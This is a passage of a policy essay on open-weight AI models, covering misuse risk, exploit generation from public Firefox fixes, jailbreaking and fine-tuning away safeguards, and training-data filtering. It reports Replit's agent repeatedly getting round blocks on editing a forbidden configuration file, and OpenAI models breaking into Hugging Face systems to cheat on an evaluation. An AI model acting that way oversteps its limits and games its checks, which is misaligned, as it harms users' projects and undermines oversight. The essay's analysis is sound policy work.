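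Krikorian wrote in Mozilla's September edition that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it", and both Moonshot and Amazon have published major models since. The letter may have helped, though nobody has shown that it changed the decision. The argument about regulatory capture has moved to the vetting of new models. In June, OpenAI proposed federal checks stricter than those in a recent order from President Trump, according to Gizmodo. Techdirt relays complaints that the government's secretive work on AI and cyber risks leaves start-ups uninformed and favours larger companies. It adds that Andreessen Horowitz, which said it backed Trump to help small companies, got a framework that is worse for those companies than Biden's.

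### What a download can't supply

Adapting an open model can be cheap. Harrison and colleagues describe how university researchers spent $300 to make Vicuna, a chatbot that competed with the leading chatbots of 2023. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA on 70,000 conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. The $300 did not cover training LLaMA or the OpenAI model that wrote the replies in those conversations. The researchers were free to build what they liked, but they relied on work that only a few companies could afford.

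That is still roughly true. Start-ups can adapt Kimi K3 but couldn't afford to train its successor. Few can even host it, so if the government ordered American hosts to drop the model, most small customers would lose it much as they lost Fable 5. A business with several suppliers already has much of the protection that open weights offer. Replit, for example, could switch its customers to other closed models while Fable 5 was unavailable.

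The choice of developers is narrow too. Mozilla found that in August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. Users of those seven models therefore depend on a handful of Chinese companies for better ones.

Supporters of open weights often point to Linux, the open-source operating system. Interconnects' *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* credits it with breaking the Windows monopoly and notes that it runs more than 90% of the world's cloud infrastructure. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own most of that infrastructure, so although Linux ended one company's control over the operating system, power shifted to the companies that own the machines.

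The signatories of the 2026 letter seem to recognise the problem, since they also ask for wider access to computing and for shared datasets and tools. Masad's proposal on 20VC for a government-started consortium to build open models goes further, because it would add another developer able to train such models. It would also need a great deal of public money and a government willing to fund models it could never withdraw.

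## The dispute over misuse

### What Masad denies and what he leaves alone

In his Freethink interview, Masad rejected the comparison of AI with nuclear weapons and said that no one had explained how a neural network could kill everyone. It is reasonable to ask for a mechanism before accepting a claim that large. But many critics of open weights make a smaller claim, that a capable model anyone can download will help some people break into computers or make weapons. That could be true even if AI could never kill everyone, and the harm could still be serious, as when a gang locks a hospital's computers for ransom.

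Masad does not appear to have answered the smaller claim in public. He came closest in spring 2025, when Nathan Labenz interviewed him for *The Perfect Substrate for AGI, with Replit CEO Amjad Masad*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Labenz asked whether AI systems might run amok on Replit's servers, and Masad responded with a story about Replit's agent. The company did not want the agent to edit a configuration file that could break a customer's project. Engineers told the agent to leave the file alone, but it edited the file anyway. When they made the edit produce an error, the agent wrote a script that got around the block. When they sealed the file off, the agent asked the customer to paste in code it had written.

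Masad found this more funny than frightening. He said such behaviour could destroy data or harm users, but said of a catastrophe, "I just don't see it yet." He said he was by default sceptical of being too concerned with AI safety, but was always willing to change his mind. Really destructive behaviour, he said, would call for more investment in security.

Masad expected the fight against misbehaving AI to resemble Replit's fight against people who use its servers to mine cryptocurrency or attack other websites. He said Replit used to be much more open, until this abuse forced it to close some systems and limit others. He was talking about agents, not open weights, and the comparison doesn't help the case for open weights. Replit can fight these people because they use its machines, but Moonshot can't limit or ban someone who runs Kimi K3 on his own machine.

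Masad also told Labenz that models should become superhuman in fields where a computer can check the result, such as mathematics, and that coding is close to being such a field. Hacking fits that description well, since a computer can check whether an attack succeeded. About a year later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) call it the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) from start to finish on its own. Masad does not seem to have said whether this changed his mind.

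### What a developer gives up

The worry about misuse dates from the first version of Llama. Meta meant it for approved researchers, but the weights leaked within about a week. In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that Meta seemed to have done little to stop the model from helping with dangerous or criminal tasks. In one of their examples, Llama wrote a note asking for money while pretending to be someone's son, which ChatGPT refused to do. The example was weak because a fraudster hardly needs a language model to write such a note, but the senators' general point has held up better.

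A developer who publishes a model's weights can no longer watch for misuse, ban abusers or withdraw the model. A closed model may refuse a dangerous request, and if a clever prompt gets past the refusal, a separate program called a classifier can block the answer. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* points out that a classifier gives no meaningful protection when people run the model on hardware they control. The refusals come with the downloaded model, but users can remove them by fine-tuning.

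The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists the same problems but also credits open models with large benefits for research and business. Supporters of open weights don't really dispute these problems; the disagreement is over how much harm follows from them. In the July 2026 letter, NVIDIA, Replit and the other signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. Replit has therefore accepted the premise of the misuse argument, though Masad has not done so in his own name.

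### Marginal risk in one browser

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, older open models and other tools. It is hard to measure because it depends on what attackers would have done otherwise.

An experiment with the Firefox browser shows how the estimate depends on the circumstances. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, it can publish the corrected source code before the update reaches users. Anyone who studies the correction can work out the flaw and attack people still waiting for the update. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave this task to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in August. It produced working attacks on six recent releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A user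 could lose files and saved passwords just by loading the attacker's web page.

If an equally capable closed model were already on sale and helped anyone who asked, releasing GLM-5.3 would add little to the risk of misuse. Attackers might save some money and would leave no record with a developer, but they could have carried out their attacks anyway.

Closed models that can write exploits usually refuse to help attackers. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with safeguards. The skill already existed, but GLM-5.3's release gives access to it to attackers who can't write exploits themselves. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, and its researchers counted successes in simulated tests, not real break-ins. But stronger refusals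 would not have made GLM-5.3 much safer, because anyone with a copy can train it to stop refusing.

The risk would be greater if the open model were the best in the world, because defenders could not have learned what to expect from an earlier model. Z.ai claimed something close to this for GLM-5.3, which beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of cybersecurity skill, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). The company also reported finding 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old. However, the model did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests.

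A complete estimate would also compare GLM-5.3 with older open models and with skilled humans. If GLM-5.2 could have exploited the same Firefox fixes for $2,000, GLM-5.3 mostly made an existing attack cheaper.

### What the head start is worth

In broader tests, open models trailed closed ones at hacking. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. According to The Decoder, one part of the tests consisted of 70 tasks, ranging from non-technical work to expert problems in areas such as cryptography and web exploitation. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 from November 2025. The other part tested how well the models could attack simulated networks on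 their own.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached a similar figure for GLM-5.3 that October, using an index that Epoch AI built. The two groups used different tests, so their numbers can't show whether the gap has started to grow again, but both results suggest that Z.ai's win on CyberGym was an exception.

A six-month lag gives defenders time to prepare. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes this argument about an AI takeover, but calls human misuse "more troubling". Anthropic tried to use its lead this way by restricting Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. GLM-5.3 came out four months after Anthropic announced the programme. In September the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged GLM-5.3 the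 most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

The Firefox experiment shows a problem with this plan, which is that when defenders fix a vulnerability in software whose source code is public, the fix gives attackers a clue to the flaw. A head start therefore protects only the people who install the fix before someone turns it into an exploit. That may work for a browser that updates itself within days, but it won't do much for a factory whose server has run the same software since 2015.

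### Leaving the dangerous skill out

Because users can strip safeguards from a finished model, some developers have tried to limit the dangerous skills it learns in the first place.

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested how dangerous a determined attacker could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how the company trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The resulting model still fell short of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "high" risk level. Compared with other open models, it slightly increased what people could do in biology. The comparison with open models matters more, because o3 had safeguards and an attacker couldn't count on its help. This was a good test, and more developers should run it, but its reassuring result applies to a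 model that is now far behind.

Filtering the training data goes further. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats and then trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text did not restore the missing knowledge, and the filtering did not noticeably harm unrelated abilities. The models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so a search tool might undo some of the benefit. The experiment also did not test whether the method works as well on a model hundreds of times larger.

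Moonshot tried something similar on a very large model. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the company had removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot gave up some performance for safety, but the model it published still scored far higher than its predecessor, which had scored 33%. The removal erased only about a sixth of the improvement the new model would otherwise have made.

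Dangerous biological knowledge is probably easier to filter out of a model than hacking ability. Making a pathogen depends partly on specialised facts that most customers never need. Hacking draws on the same understanding of code that makes a model useful to Replit, so a developer can't remove much of that understanding without ruining the product.

### Whether openness helps attackers or defenders more

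The signatories of the July letter argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to detect and respond to threats. They say open models let many teams find and fix vulnerabilities. They add that closed models are not inherently safe, since people can breach or misuse them, and they can fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

Hugging Face had a chance to test the argument that same month, after OpenAI's closed models broke into its systems in an attempt to cheat on an internal evaluation, as Forlini reported. Hugging Face defended itself using GLM-5.2, an open model. A company can run such a model on its own machines, without sending records of the break-in to another AI developer or waiting for one to approve its request. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it was likely to choose one. The episode is still good evidence that open models help defenders, though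 it doesn't show whether they help attackers more.

In the reply that Anthropic published a few days after the letter, Dario Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed that they strengthen competition. But he rejected the assumption that broad access necessarily favours defenders, and wrote that the opposite seemed "at least as likely". In his example from biology, a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid vaccines.

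This is the strongest part of his reply, because defence is slower in biology. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to people. Amodei was describing what future models might do, though, and most of the public evidence about open models concerns hacking, where defenders can move fastest. Successful defence against hacking would be weak evidence that biological attacks could also be stopped.

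Amodei argued that banning American businesses from using open models would not reduce misuse, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants testing to be mandatory before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with exemptions for weaker models such as those from start-ups and universities. He conceded that the testing would have to be global to work, and thought China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest.

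Equal testing would still be harder for open models to pass. A closed model with a dangerous skill could pass if its safeguards held, but testers would have to examine an open model with its safeguards removed, because some users would run it that way. A model like GLM-5.3 might never get permission. That may be the right outcome, but it means Amodei and Masad really do disagree, even though neither wants a ban. Masad opposes any regulation of foundation models, and Amodei's main proposal on misuse would regulate them.

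Masnick's Techdirt article *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) is much harsher about Anthropic. He adds in the headline that the company wants to ban "everything that makes them good". He mainly objects to its campaign against distillation, which he regards as a form of learning rather than theft, and he points out that Anthropic paid a large settlement over pirated books. He also notes that Anthropic has never released an open-weight model and warns that restrictions would leave the world building on non-American models. These are fair reasons to be suspicious of Anthropic's motives, but they are irrelevant to whether a virus is easier to weaponise than to stop.

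The cyber risk of open models has become uncertain enough that Nathan Lambert, an advocate of open models who writes Interconnects, has begun to doubt his own view. In early autumn he argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. He expected more attacks, but as "an acceleration" rather than "a step change in risk". He noted that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and little seemed to have changed. A flood of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software followed, which people called Black October. At the end of that month, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted that he was nervous and that "fine" might be the wrong word. He also pointed out that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack. A hacker with a Firefox exploit, for example, still has to get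 people to visit his page.

Black October is hard to use as evidence for either side. A count of disclosed vulnerabilities doesn't show how many people used open models to find them, and it will rise when either defenders or attackers do their work well. Actual damage would be a better measure, but investigators would still need to know which model the attackers had used.

In *Security vulnerabilities across the internet*, a post on Replit's blog, Kennedy (2026) said that AI was making more vulnerabilities easy to find and that security teams would face more pressure. He didn't mention open weights, and he was writing for Replit, not for Masad. He told customers that Replit was patching its infrastructure and blocking exploits for them, which it can do because it manages the environment their apps run in. People who run their own servers have to install the fixes themselves, and they now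 have less time to do it.
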